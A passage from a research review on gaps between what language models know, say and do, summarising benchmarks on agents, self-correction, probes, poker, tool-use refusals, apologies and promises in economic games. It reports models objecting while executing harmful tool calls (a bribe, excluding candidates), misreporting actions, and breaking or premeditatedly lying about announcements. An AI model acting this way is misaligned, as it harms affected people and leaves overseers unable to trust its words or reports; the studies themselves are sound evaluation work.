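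Other benchmarks had compared agents with reference policies that used information the agents never received. An agent could then fall short because it didn't know something or because it failed to act on it. Deb and Krishnan's reference policy gets the same weekly reports as the agent. It uses them to update the probability of each hidden condition, simulates about 200 possible futures, and picks the cheapest order from a short menu. At the bottom of the scale is a simple rule that tops up the stock to a fixed level and ignores every warning sign. An agent's skill score is

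(cost of the simple rule − cost of the agent) / (cost of the simple rule − cost of the reference policy),

so 0 is as good as ignoring the signs and 1 is as good as the reference policy. In one game the simple rule cost $9,101, the reference policy $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, which gives Claude a score of 0.26.

| Model | Hidden problems named | Average skill score | Games cheaper than the simple rule | Weeks out of stock, problem named | Weeks out of stock, problem missed |
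|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 of 50 | 26% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 of 50 | 34% | 19% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 of 50 | 24% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 of 50 | 26% | 11% |

All four models noticed most of the problems, usually in the week they began, and the two worst performers noticed them slightly sooner than the others. Differences in noticing therefore can't explain why the models' results ranged from fairly good to worse than the simple rule. The stockout rates are harder to interpret. All the models ran out of stock more often in weeks when they had named the problem than in weeks when they had missed it. Deb and Krishnan's explanation is that the problems that are easiest to notice also do the most damage. A stockout can also result from an order placed weeks earlier.

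Claude Sonnet 5 ran out of stock most often after a correct diagnosis. In one game, it recognized that the port was congested and stopped ordering by sea. Two weeks after its shelves had emptied, it wrote that it had "a very large pipeline" of 104 units in transit, and ordered nothing. It was counting on goods held up by the congestion it had identified. The reference policy kept placing modest orders, which arrived when the port cleared. DeepSeek-V4-Pro instead overreacted when a canal closed for two weeks. With 117 units on the way and sales of about 20 a week, it ordered 80 more, paid for air freight and locked in shipping rates for a month.

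In these failures, the models diagnosed the problem correctly, but that isn't enough to make the right choice. A manager can know that a port is closed without knowing how much to order. Claude's decision to order nothing followed from its stated but mistaken belief that enough stock was coming. The reference policy also had an advantage because it used the exact probabilities with which each condition begins and ends, while the models had only a description in words. GPT-5.4's behavior looks more like a knowing-doing gap in the strict sense. In 87% of the games that contained a price spike, it never locked in freight rates, although it named the spikes in its rationales. The experiment doesn't show whether it also knew that locking rates would save money.

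### The same error in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested more directly whether models lack the ability to correct an error or have it and don't use it. Tsui placed the same wrong answer either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, then let the model continue. In the paper's example, the question is "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" and the wrong answer is "The answer is 3." When the error is in the user's message, the model corrects it and explains that the sum is 2. When the error is in its own reply, the model adds nothing and ends its turn.

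The comparison covers 286 trivial questions like this one, 1,313 grade-school math solutions with an inserted mistake, and 448 harder math solutions with mistakes that a language model had really made. Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (share of own errors corrected) / (share of the user's errors corrected),

where the errors are identical and a correction counts if the model reaches the right final answer. The blind spot is 0 if the position of the error makes no difference, and 1 if the model corrects only the user. It averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that were not trained to reason at length. Claude Sonnet 4 recovered from 99.7% of the trivial errors in the user's message and from 42.7% of the same errors in its own reply. Nobody can explain that difference by saying that Claude didn't know the answers.

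Tsui then added the word "Wait" after the model's wrong answer, which reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Averaged over the three test sets, Qwen3-14B's recovery rate in non-thinking mode rose from 11.7% to 86.8%, slightly above its rate in thinking mode without the added word. "Wait" doesn't identify the wrong step or give the right answer, so the models must have been able to work those out themselves. This fits the prediction that a nearly empty cue can be enough.

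However, "Wait" suggests that something is wrong, and every item in the three sets does contain an error, so we can't tell from the improvement how many right answers "Wait" would spoil. The doubting users in the experiments by Laban and colleagues gave as little information as "Wait" does, and models abandoned many right answers in response. "Wait" also keeps the model from ending its turn. Some of the blind spot on trivial questions may be a tendency to stop after a complete answer, whether or not it is right. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who wrote the error from the effect of where it appears.

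Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. People who write or rate example answers prefer polished ones, and models that generate training examples have learned the same preference. As a result, the examples rarely show a writer making a mistake and then catching it. To check this, Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm", in several training collections. In five ordinary collections of example answers, the median answer contained none of them. In two collections written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Reasoning texts are much longer, but that accounts for only part of the difference.

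A training experiment supports this explanation. Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 samples of reasoning that included corrections, and its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. More than 98% of the samples had nothing to do with math, while two of the three test sets consist of math problems, so the model is unlikely to have simply learned more math. After training, it still recovered from only 36% of the mistakes in its own grade-school math solutions, versus 56% of those in the user's message. Reasoning models, which see many corrections in training, had small blind spots or none.

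Most of these results come from errors that someone else put into the model's reply. Tsui also collected errors that three small models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them to the models as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Some of the problems were of olympiad difficulty, but without the two hardest sources the models still caught only 10.5% to 12.5% of the math errors. A model's own errors tend to be hard for it to recognize, and the first account still explains most of them well. The blind spot of 64.5% applies to errors the model can recognize, which excludes most of small models' own errors, so it doesn't estimate how many everyday errors a model could fix if it tried.

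### Information that a probe can read

The remaining evidence comes from the model's activations, which are the numbers that each layer computes for every token of text. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on these numbers without changing the model. They collect activations for many labeled examples and fit one weight to each number so that the weighted sum predicts the label as well as possible. If the probe succeeds on examples it was not trained on, the activations contain information about the label.

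Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave 400 patient messages and notes to Qwen 2.5 7B and asked it what action to recommend. Of these, 144 described a hazard, such as a drug interaction or an emergency in pregnancy. The model's answers caught 65 of the hazards (45.1%), but a probe on one of its later layers separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 98.2%. This means that the probe had a 98.2% chance of scoring a randomly chosen hazardous case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 50%.

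Basu and colleagues subtract one figure from the other and report a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does. The two figures measure different things, so the subtraction has no clear meaning. A fairer comparison is accuracy across all cases, which was 96% for the probe and 70% for the model's answers. This comparison still overstates the gap, because software searched the answers for fixed phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed equivalents like "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better search, the measured share of hazards caught rose from 45.1% to 72.9%.

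The main objection, which would hold even if the numbers were exact, is that a probe can read information that the model doesn't use. The researchers train the probe with the correct labels, so it learns to do the task itself and needs only activations that preserve enough of the original text. For example, it can learn to detect the words "chest pain" in the activations even if the model never used them to infer that the patient is in danger.

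This study gives good reasons to take the objection seriously. The probe reached an AUROC of 96% at the first layer examined, before the model had done most of its processing. The hazardous and harmless cases also came mostly from different sources. A physician invented 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. A classifier that labeled everything the physician wrote as hazardous would be right in 80% of cases and have an AUROC of about 83%. The probe did better than that, but some of its success could come from differences in writing style.

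To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the behavior changes. Basu and colleagues tried several methods. The best one added a fixed vector to the activations to move them toward the activations from hazards the model had caught. At the highest strength, it corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but made 4 of the 65 correct detections wrong. Another method identified 3,695 internal features associated with hazards, but strengthening the top 20 changed none of the model's decisions. These failures may mean that the model doesn't use the information the probe detects, or only that the methods are too crude to alter it properly. A study of tool use that Deb and Krishnan cite suggests one way information could get lost. Probes could detect both the model's belief that an action was needed and the action it took, but the directions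 representing the two diverged in later layers.

For two small models, Tsui calculated the average difference between the activations after an error in the model's own reply and those after the same error in the user's message. Shifting the activations toward the user-message state made the models correct more of their own errors, while shifts in a random direction generally had little effect. The direction came from one set of math problems and also worked on other questions. Because the text stayed the same, the shift can't have supplied the right answers, so the models must already have been able to produce them. Adding "Wait" also prompted corrections but hardly moved the activations along this direction, which suggests that more than one mechanism can keep a model from using what it knows.

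## The view that models act on their conclusions and the fault lies earlier

A model has to decide what to do before it acts on what it knows. On the third account, models nearly always carry out their decisions, and the errors occur in how they reach them. If an agent promised to ask before deleting files and then deleted a folder without asking, it would have decided after the promise that it didn't need to ask about that folder. If so, anyone who read that decision in time could have stopped the deletion.

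Several cases described above fit this account, including the example response from the button game, Claude Sonnet 5's decision to order no stock, and most of GPT-5.2's broken announcements in the Diner's Dilemma. Each time, the action matched a decision the model had already written down. To find out how typical this is, researchers have to check the reasoning and the action separately across many decisions.

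### The two steps in a poker hand

In a 2026 experiment, language models played Texas Hold'em poker in a simulator. For each move, the experiment tested whether the model's stated decision followed from its reasoning and whether the move matched that decision.

Poker reasoning is easy to check because a simple rule needs only two numbers. A player's equity is roughly the chance of winning the pot. The pot odds are the price of staying in the hand:

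pot odds = cost of calling / (pot + cost of calling).

The rule is to fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, and call otherwise. In the most detailed version of the prompt, the model had to write its estimate of each number, the rule, and a labeled decision, and then give its move in a format the simulator could read.

Suppose the pot holds 30 chips and calling costs 10. The pot odds are 10/40 = 0.25, so under the rule, a model should raise with any equity above 0.30. If the model estimates its equity at 0.42 but writes "call" and then calls, it has acted on its decision, even though that decision contradicts its own numbers. A researcher who compared only the numbers with the move would count this as a knowing-doing gap.

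| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Move contradicts the stated decision | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Decision contradicts the model's own numbers and rule | 11.3% | 3.1% |
| Equity estimate within 0.15 of the simulated value | 68.8% | 64.2% |

For Haiku, the step from reasoning to decision failed about 16 times as often as the step from decision to move. For DeepSeek the ratio was only about two to one, and its main weakness came before both steps. Bad estimates accounted for 51.5% of the errors that the experiment could classify, close calls for 40.1%, and misapplied rules for 8.4%, compared with 33.4% for Haiku. Since the move the rule recommends changes within a band only 0.05 wide, an estimate that is off by 0.15 can easily lead to the wrong move. DeepSeek often ended its turn before giving an answer, and only 62% of its replies were usable, but that is unlikely to explain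 such a large difference from Haiku.

The low mismatch rates depend on the labeled decision line. When a program inferred the decision from the model's free text instead, the measured mismatch rate was 22% to 26%. Free text can mention moves the model doesn't choose, so a program that searches for phrases can mistake "I'd like to raise, but calling is safer" for a decision to raise, and then count the call as a contradiction. Such errors can make a reliable agent appear to ignore a quarter of its decisions.

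The labeled line also makes the task easier. The move comes right after it and uses the same few words, so the model mostly just has to copy it. Having "DECISION: raise" at the end of its context may also make a model act more consistently than it otherwise would. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models carry out a definite decision they have just written, but keeping a vaguer promise made twenty messages earlier is a much harder test.

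### Errors in one direction

When Haiku misapplied the rule, it was too cautious 99.5% of the time, for example calling when the rule required a raise. If it had only misjudged which of two numbers was larger, its errors should have been less one-sided. This suggests that something other than the numbers influenced its decisions, such as an impression that the hand was weak.

Random slips could also explain much of this pattern if most of the mistakes came on hands where the rule says to raise. Raising is the boldest move available, so any mistake on such a hand will look cautious.

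In a more convincing follow-up test, Haiku was told to apply the rule mechanically, without second thoughts about the quality of the hand. The share of decisions misapplying the rule fell from 13.9% to 6.8%, and agreement with the simulator's reference moves rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. The instruction gave no help with arithmetic, so about half of the failures were probably hedging that Haiku could avoid. Of the remaining failures, 96.4% were still cautious.

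Putting a rule in the prompt did much less. Haiku's agreement with the reference was 53.1% with a prompt that asked only for good play and 54.6% with one that contained a pot-odds rule. For a third model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, agreement fell from 55.9% to 49.3%. DeepSeek's rose from 54.7% to 59.9%, but the differences among its prompts were not statistically significant. The study's explanation is that Haiku already knew the rule but had trouble applying it, while DeepSeek's limitation was its estimates of equity, which a rule can't improve. A simpler explanation is that the prompt with the rule told the models to do the estimates in their heads and reply with only a move, and the rule didn't say when to raise instead of calling.

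Haiku's caution may not even have been bad poker. In the example above, a call wins 0.42 × 40 − 10 = 6.8 chips on average if nobody bets again. But the reference moves come from a simple heuristic, and a good player also considers position and later betting. Comparing the model's decision with its move avoids this problem, because both come from the model. However, that comparison covers only one game and two models, and the model had only four kinds of move to choose from in each hand.

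### Refusals that accompany the refused action

Tool use provides the most direct evidence against the third account. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 models 108 unethical office requests, such as showing only male candidates to recruiters or deleting documents before a court could ask for them. The requests came in five languages, with several kinds of social pressure, and with or without an instruction to refuse unethical requests. The models had 21 ordinary office tools, which returned simulated results.

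In 16,822 cases, a model made a tool call that could change something and contained at least one real detail. Using the request, the final reply and the calls, another model, o4-mini, classified 8.57% of these cases as ones where the model refused or objected in words while its calls carried out the harmful request. For Llama 4 Scout, the share was 50.4% (137 of 272 cases). Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 made no such calls.

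Two models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 3.1 8B, produced about half of the 1,441 mismatches, and without them the average share falls to 4.7%. Bonás and colleagues also replayed the stored calls in a mock company with invented employees and files. Calls that came with an objection changed something in 69% of cases, compared with 74% for calls from models that simply complied, so an objection didn't mean that the call was harmless.

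The judge's errors make the 8.57% uncertain. One author labeled 83 of the Portuguese cases by hand, without knowing which model had produced them. Bonás and colleagues then estimated the true share by taking the proportion of real mismatches that author found under each of the judge's labels and weighting it by how common the label was.

| Judge's label | Share of all cases | Checked by hand | Real mismatches found | Contribution to the estimate |
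|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complied | 86.19% | 24 | 2 | 7.2 points |
| Objected but acted | 8.57% | 21 | 14 | 5.7 points |
| Reported or escalated the request | 4.07% | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Unclear | 1.17% | 13 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated total is 12.89%, with a 95% interval from 4.89% to 24.08%. More than half of it comes from two cases that the judge had labeled as compliance. If there had been no such cases, the estimate would have been 5.7%, and with four it would have been about 20%. The interval also assumes that the judge makes the same errors in Hindi or Mandarin as in Portuguese, which nobody checked. On a smaller sample, two other judge models found mismatches about as often as o4-mini or slightly less often, but different judges can miss the same cases.

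Even if the judge made no mistakes, timing would be a problem, because the judge read the model's final reply, which can come after the tool calls. In one case, a user asked Qwen3-14B to bribe an environmental inspector and record the payment as consulting. The model sent the 50,000 Brazilian reais, changed the description, confirmed that it had done so, and then warned that bribery is prohibited. This behavior is alarming, but it doesn't show a model deciding against a payment and making it anyway, because the objection came too late to prevent the payment.

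Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, found the same order in a simpler setting. They gave seven open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters a web address and asked them to use the page for a harmful task. Of the turns in which a model fetched the page, 33.6% also contained a refusal, written after the model had issued the call. Refusing at that point may be sensible, because fetching a page does little damage and the model can still decline to use it. But on average across the seven models, 74.5% of responses after a fetch were harmful.

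Both studies report mismatches as a share of the calls models made. To judge whether models act on their refusals, we need the share of refusals accompanied by the refused action, which can be very different. In about 176,600 of the Lumen-bench runs, the model called no tool. If even half of those runs contained a refusal, then by the judge's count fewer than 2% of refusals were accompanied by the harmful call. That would match the third account's prediction that models usually act on their refusals.

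*Mind the GAP* (2026) reports the more useful share, that of verbal refusals accompanied by a forbidden call, and its result is much worse for the third account. Under prompts that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in words 266 times and attempted a forbidden call in 211 of those interactions (79.3%). Under prompts that stressed safety, all the models improved substantially, and Claude's rate was 1.0%. The refusals and calls occurred together, so these figures don't establish that GPT-5.2 had decided to refuse before it made the call. They do show that its refusals were a very unreliable guide to its actions under the prompts that encouraged tool use.

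*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared how models handled unsafe requests in ordinary chat and when they had tools. Up to 66% of the requests that a model refused in chat led to unsafe behavior with tools. This doesn't show that models fail to act on their refusals, because the chat refusal was not in the model's context when it chose a tool, so the model may have reached a different decision. An internal signal associated with refusal was weaker during tool selection in four of the five models, which fits that reading. But the weaker signal can't be the whole explanation, because restoring it reversed only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the five.

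### The right answer somewhere in the reasoning

Mismatches also appear when nobody asks the model to do harm. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 2,005 cancer-care decisions taken from treatment guidelines and published cases. In 3.1% to 9.1% of decisions, depending on the model, the reasoning contained the correct next step but the final answer was not fully correct. They call this a knowledge-to-action gap and describe it as a failure of decision.

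The scoring program detected only that the reasoning mentioned the right step, not that the model had concluded it was right. In a typical case, the guideline allowed two or three treatments, and the model listed the correct one among them and then asked for more information. In other cases, the model identified the genetic marker that should settle the choice but then presented several treatments side by side. These models had failed to decide on a treatment, and their final answers accurately reflected that indecision.

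Some of them may have been right to wait, because elsewhere in the paper Zhang and colleagues count questions with several permitted treatments among those where a model should ask for more information before acting. Two cancer specialists agreed with the program's verdicts on the final answers in 93.1% of their reviews, but those reviews didn't test whether a mention in the reasoning amounted to a decision. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest gap, 3.1%, and also the lowest score on the guideline questions. It committed to an action more readily than most of the others, often the wrong one, so a small gap here isn't a sign of good judgment.

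Agents that operate phones are better evidence of a fault in the last step, from reasoning to action. *Say One Thing, Do Another?* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared each agent's reasoning and action with the correct action for that screen. Agents more often took a wrong action after correct reasoning than a correct action after faulty reasoning. Larger models had fewer of these mismatches overall, but even the largest often failed to act on correct reasoning.

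Here too, a model had to infer the decision from free text. It was shown the screen and the earlier steps, because a phrase like "click the confirm button below" means little without them. But when the reasoning was vague, the model could have used that context to work out the correct tap itself, and then credited the agent with a decision the agent never made. Dong and colleagues checked the inferences against human labels, but they discarded cases that the two annotators disagreed about or couldn't decide, where the model was most likely to be wrong.

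Even with perfect inferences, agents would still fail to carry out some of their decisions. An action counted as correct only if both its type and its details matched, so an agent that meant to press "confirm" but tapped the wrong part of the screen was marked wrong. Its decision was sound, but its action didn't match what it had said it would do. A stronger commitment to the plan wouldn't have helped, because the agent had already tried to follow it.

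### Where the last step holds and how to measure it

Models seem to act on their decisions most reliably when they have just written a definite one and the action needs only a word or two. They do so less reliably when the action is difficult, such as a precise tap on a screen. Refusals are a special case because a model can produce the refusal and the tool call as separate parts of its output. Much of refusal training uses only written replies, so it may not fully carry over to tool calls.

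Nawal and colleagues tested that possibility by training each of their models on 80 written refusals and 80 ordinary answers, none with tool calls. Harmful calls fell by 20 to 62 percentage points in three models, which still made nearly all their harmless calls. In the other four, the training also disrupted harmless tool use, so their results are weak evidence about refusals. Learning to refuse in words can therefore change what a model does with tools, but some harmful calls remained even in the first three models. They trained each model only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

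A better measurement would have the model state its decision before it acts, in a fixed form and with the same options that the action offers, such as "refuse" or "fetch the page." Writing the decision could itself change the behavior, so some runs should omit it to test whether the actions differ. Researchers should then compare the decision with the action log, which also records the order of events, rather than with the model's closing summary. In one Lumen-bench case, Qwen3-14B reported excluding 54 job candidates, a figure it had copied from the simulated feedback, but the same call excluded nobody when Bonás and colleagues replayed it.

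The count should include every relevant decision, including refusals followed by no action. If a judge model has to classify free text, people should check its labels, especially the most common one. In Lumen-bench, checking 500 of the cases labeled as compliance instead of 24 would have reduced the uncertainty from that label from about ±10 percentage points to about ±2. These steps would not show that the stated decision governs the action, since both may have been determined before the model wrote either.

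## The view that apologies and promises are made for the listener

On the fourth account, many apologies and promises suit the point the conversation has reached, while the model's next action depends on other things, such as the operator's instructions or the next customer's request. They resemble a model's refusal of a harmful request after it has already made the tool call, which can't have affected the call. An agent that has deleted a folder would apologize and promise to ask next time because people usually respond that way to an upset owner, and the promise would do little to make it ask.

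If this view is right, a model's apologies should depend more on whether someone has complained than on whether the model did anything wrong, and removing an apology from the context should barely change the model's next action. The best support for the view concerns the first prediction, because what triggers an apology is much easier to study than what an apology changes.

*Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) gives an example from Microsoft Copilot. A user opened a conversation by saying that an answer from the other day had been wrong and had cost them $130. Before the user had said what the question was, Copilot said it was "really sorry" and offered to "make sure I provide the correct information this time." The frequent apologies in experiments by Laban and colleagues, where users disputed both right and wrong answers, show the same readiness to apologize on a larger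 scale.

### What an apology commits a speaker to

Philosophers call an apology a performative, because saying "I apologize" in the right circumstances is itself the act of apologizing. An apology commits the speaker to something, though it isn't true or false in the way a report is. Magnus and colleagues start from the philosopher Nick Smith's list of twelve features of a "categorical" apology, the weightiest kind. The speaker acknowledges the facts, accepts blame, regrets the harm and names the principle that made it wrong. The tenth feature is a commitment to reform, in which the speaker undertakes not to do the same thing again and proves it by resisting later temptations. A bank's recorded apology to callers on hold has almost none of these features, and callers don't expect it to lead to shorter waits.

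Smith's list describes an ideal, so a real apology can lack some of the features. Magnus and colleagues go further and argue that chatbots can't apologize at all, because they lack the intentions, first-person beliefs and capacity for long-term plans that an apology requires. This is disputed, and Magnus and colleagues mention two philosophers, Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne, who think the models behind advanced chatbots probably have something like beliefs.

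Researchers can test whether a model that has apologized is less likely to repeat the error without settling that dispute or deciding whether the model feels remorse. Only the commitment to reform matters for this test. Magnus and colleagues wouldn't take better behavior after an apology as evidence of a change of heart, but they allow that future chatbots might credibly signal that they will avoid similar errors. They also point out that many chatbots keep nothing from one conversation to the next. Such a chatbot's promise to do better lapses when the conversation ends, whatever the model's reason for making it, just as a promised reminder fails if the chatbot has no scheduler.

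### How training on approval can reward the wording

Companies train chatbots partly on human judgments. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two replies to the same conversation and choose the one they prefer. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each reply a score. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely.

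Suppose a user complains that a booking is for the wrong day. One reply just corrects the date, while another also says, "I'm sorry. I'll confirm dates with you from now on." If raters prefer the longer reply, training makes such apologies and promises more common. The raters never see the next booking, so the promise earns the same reward whether or not the model would keep it.

Other kinds of training do check results. An agent might get its reward only if the right reservation is in the database at the end of a long task, so it would lose reward if it failed to confirm dates. But an agent that confirmed dates without promising to would get the same reward. Such training improves the agent's behavior but doesn't necessarily make its promises a better guide to that behavior.

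Researchers could test directly whether training for approval rewards apologetic wording by showing raters or a reward model pairs of replies that differ only in the apology. They could also compare a model before and after this training to see whether apologies become more common while repeated errors stay as frequent. Magnus and colleagues cite less direct evidence from research in which users preferred chatbot apologies that explained what had happened and expressed empathy. Raters may well share this preference, but that is an inference from the research on users.

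Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, found that ChatGPT's apologies were associated with continued use. They sorted 10,536 messages from December 2022 to January 2024, donated by 36 undergraduates, into categories and used a regression to find which categories in one week predicted more use in the next. Apologies were the strongest positive predictor, with a coefficient of 30.75, followed by questions about applying a theory, with 17.52.

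This evidence is about which students came back, not what training rewards, and something other than the apology may have brought them back. ChatGPT's apologies often came with a corrected answer, and the regression doesn't separate apologies with a correction from those without one. Students who stay to argue about a wrong answer may also be more committed users. In a separate analysis, apologies did not significantly predict how long students kept using ChatGPT.

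In one debugging conversation of 91 turns, ChatGPT apologized in 15 turns and never produced a working fix, and the student gave up. The first account explains this as well as the view that the apologies were only for show, since ChatGPT may have kept apologizing because it couldn't find the bug. To tell the two apart, researchers need a task in which the model can easily do what it has promised.

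### Cheap talk and the Prisoner's Dilemma

Simple economic games meet that condition, because keeping a promise in them takes a single word or number. Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and doesn't bind the sender. Cheap talk can still be informative, as when two drivers agree to keep to the right and both want to do what they said. It is least reliable when the sender gains by saying one thing and doing another.

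The Prisoner's Dilemma creates this conflict. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In one version, they receive penalty points, and a player's own penalty is as follows.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2 | 10 |
| Player defects | 0 | 6 |

Defecting gives a player the lower penalty whatever the other player does. But if both defect, each gets 6 penalty points instead of the 2 they would get if both cooperated. A player who apologizes for defecting and then cooperates gets a higher penalty in that round than by defecting again. Cooperating can lower a player's total penalty only over several rounds, if the other player cooperates too.

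### Apologies and the moves that follow

In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play this game against each other, with these penalties and two variations on them. They assigned the result of the first round instead of letting the models play it, for example by telling a model that it had defected while its partner cooperated. Each copy then decided whether to apologize, wrote a message of up to 30 words if it did, and chose a reason from a list. The researchers showed both copies the messages in a separate prompt and asked for their next move, so each apology was in the context when the model acted.

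The study produced 8,640 game records from four models. The cooperation rates below come from the 8,160 games in which apologizing was free. In most of these, the prompt described an earlier round and who had apologized after it.

| Model | Cooperates after defecting alone and apologizing | Its partner cooperates | Cooperates after mutual defection and apologizing | Its partner cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
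| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 79% | 87% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 49% | 50% |

Mistral comes closest to apologizing for show. After mutual defection, it cooperated in 49% of games when it had apologized and 94% when it hadn't. It also apologized nearly every time its partner had exploited it, even though it had nothing to apologize for, and then cooperated only about 20% of the time. In all 30 games of this kind with no earlier round, both copies apologized and then defected.

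Claude's apologies were a better sign of cooperation. After defecting alone, it cooperated in 73% of games with an apology and 41% without one. After mutual defection, the figures were 79% and 51%. The relationship reversed when Claude had cooperated and its partner had defected, with Claude cooperating in 48% of games after apologizing and 68% otherwise.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always cooperated after apologizing for a defection, and they rarely apologized for anything else. In games that described an earlier round, GPT-5.5 apologized 95 percentage points more often after exploiting its partner than after its partner had exploited it. The difference was 97 points for Gemini and 14 for Claude, while Mistral apologized 11 points less often when it was at fault. The GPT-5.5 and Gemini results seem to count against the fourth account, on which apologies depend more on complaints than on fault.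 However, the wronged player in this game is also the one likely to be upset, so the design can't show whether the models were taking responsibility or being tactful. Mistral's apologies to a partner who had just exploited it fit neither explanation. They may be a reflex or an attempt to win the partner over.

The models chose when to apologize, so all these comparisons show only associations. After defecting alone, Claude apologized in about 70% of games if both players had apologized in the earlier round, but in only 23% if it alone had apologized. A friendly history might encourage both apologies and cooperation, so the two would occur together even if the apology had no effect. Something similar could explain Mistral's reversal. GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologized so regularly after defecting that there are almost no games without an apology to compare, and they might have cooperated anyway.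 Since the next move comes from a separate prompt, Ufeoshi and colleagues could have measured the apology's effect by leaving it out of that prompt in a random half of the games.

Gemini cooperated 99% of the time after apologizing for a defection, but the other copy of Gemini, which had read the apology, cooperated only 46% of the time. The other copy either didn't treat the apology as reliable or took advantage of it.

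### Apologies with a payment

People tend to see an apology as more sincere when the person apologizing makes a sacrifice. In the remaining 480 games, a model that apologized could also take over some of its partner's penalty points. If taking on points marked a serious apology, models should have cooperated more after doing so.

The models did not consistently cooperate after paying. After defecting while its partner cooperated, GPT-5.5 paid in 29 of 30 games, and both players then cooperated in all 29. Gemini paid in 8 of 30 and cooperated every time, but it also cooperated in all 22 games in which it apologized without paying, so the payment added nothing to what the apology indicated about Gemini's next move. Its partner, however, cooperated in all 8 games with a payment and defected in 18 of the 22 without one. Claude paid in 14 games and cooperated in only 5 of them. Mistral paid in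 all 30 and cooperated in 18. The game ended after the next move and the points affected nothing later, so a payment may have been little more than another polite gesture.

Some of the apparent hypocrisy came from confusion about the rules. The prompts called defection "Option A" and cooperation "Option B", and models sometimes mixed them up. In one game, Claude apologized, gave up two points, suggested that both players choose Option A so they would do better, and then chose Option A. It did what it had proposed but was wrong about the consequences, the kind of failure the third account describes. In another game, one copy of Claude proposed Option B and the other proposed Option A, and each then played what the other had suggested.

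In the games with payments, Mistral apologized in all 30 cases after its partner had exploited it and expressed a wish to rebuild trust. In every case, an automatic classifier judged that Mistral's explanation encouraged both players to choose Option A, and Mistral then chose it. Its choices matched its literal proposals but contradicted its talk of cooperation. Ufeoshi and colleagues can't tell whether Mistral was trying to persuade its partner or had misread the penalties.

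### Promises that lose to payoffs

Apologies only hint at what a model will do, while an announcement such as "I will catch two fish" can be checked exactly. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, models broke more than half of the announcements that Shi and colleagues had assigned to them. To find out who gained, the researchers listed every combination of announcements that a group could make in six games. Since the players are interchangeable, only the number of players making each announcement matters. For five players with six options each, this cuts 7,776 combinations to 252. They then calculated, for each combination,

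incentive to break the promise = best payoff available − payoff from keeping the promise,

assuming that everyone else does what they announced. If the result is above zero, breaking the promise pays.

In a worked example from Shi and colleagues, three players fish in a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish between them, leaving everyone with nothing. The model has announced that it will catch two fish, and the others have announced four each. If all three keep their word, the total is ten and the lake collapses. If the model catches one fish instead of two, it saves the lake and still gets a fish. Shi and colleagues call this a win-win lie. A selfish lie benefits the model at the group's expense, an altruistic one helps the group without benefiting the model, and a sabotaging one helps neither.

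When a win-win lie was available, models told one 72.9% of the time. The rate was 38.4% for selfish lies, 27.7% for altruistic ones and 19.3% for sabotaging ones. With five players, GPT-5 did not do what it had announced in 64% of scenarios. Win-win lies made up 38 of those 64 percentage points and selfish lies 22. Most of its broken promises therefore left the group no worse off by the researchers' measures, and the other players would probably have welcomed them.

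The experiment is good evidence that a payoff can easily outweigh a promise in the context. But the promises weren't the models' own, and the researchers had told the models to maximize their payout. The models' stated reasoning suggests that many gave the promise little thought. Shi and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.1, rate the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises, and by their counts about half of it never mentioned the promise. The share was 83% for GPT-5-mini and 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so a model could have considered the promise without mentioning it.

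The most reliable of the nine models, Qwen3-30B, broke 29.4% of its announcements. It also passed up more of the chances for a win-win lie than any other model, so it may just have been worse at spotting profitable moves, rather than valuing promises more.

### Private plans and public announcements

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues had agents make a private plan and then write their own announcements. They counted a broken announcement as premeditated if it already differed from the plan. Llama 4 Maverick broke more than 98% of its announcements in both the Diner's Dilemma and the El Farol game, where a bar is worth visiting only if fewer than half the group goes. Over 90% of these breaks were premeditated, as were over 90% of GPT-5.2's in the Diner's Dilemma.

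The prompt for the final choice showed each agent both its plan and its announcement, so when the two conflicted, the agent had to go against something it had written. Three of the six games offer only two actions, so an agent that broke its announcement in a conflict must have followed its plan. The published breakdown implies that plan and announcement conflicted in 55% of the decisions in those three games, and that the agents followed the plan in 90% of the conflicts.

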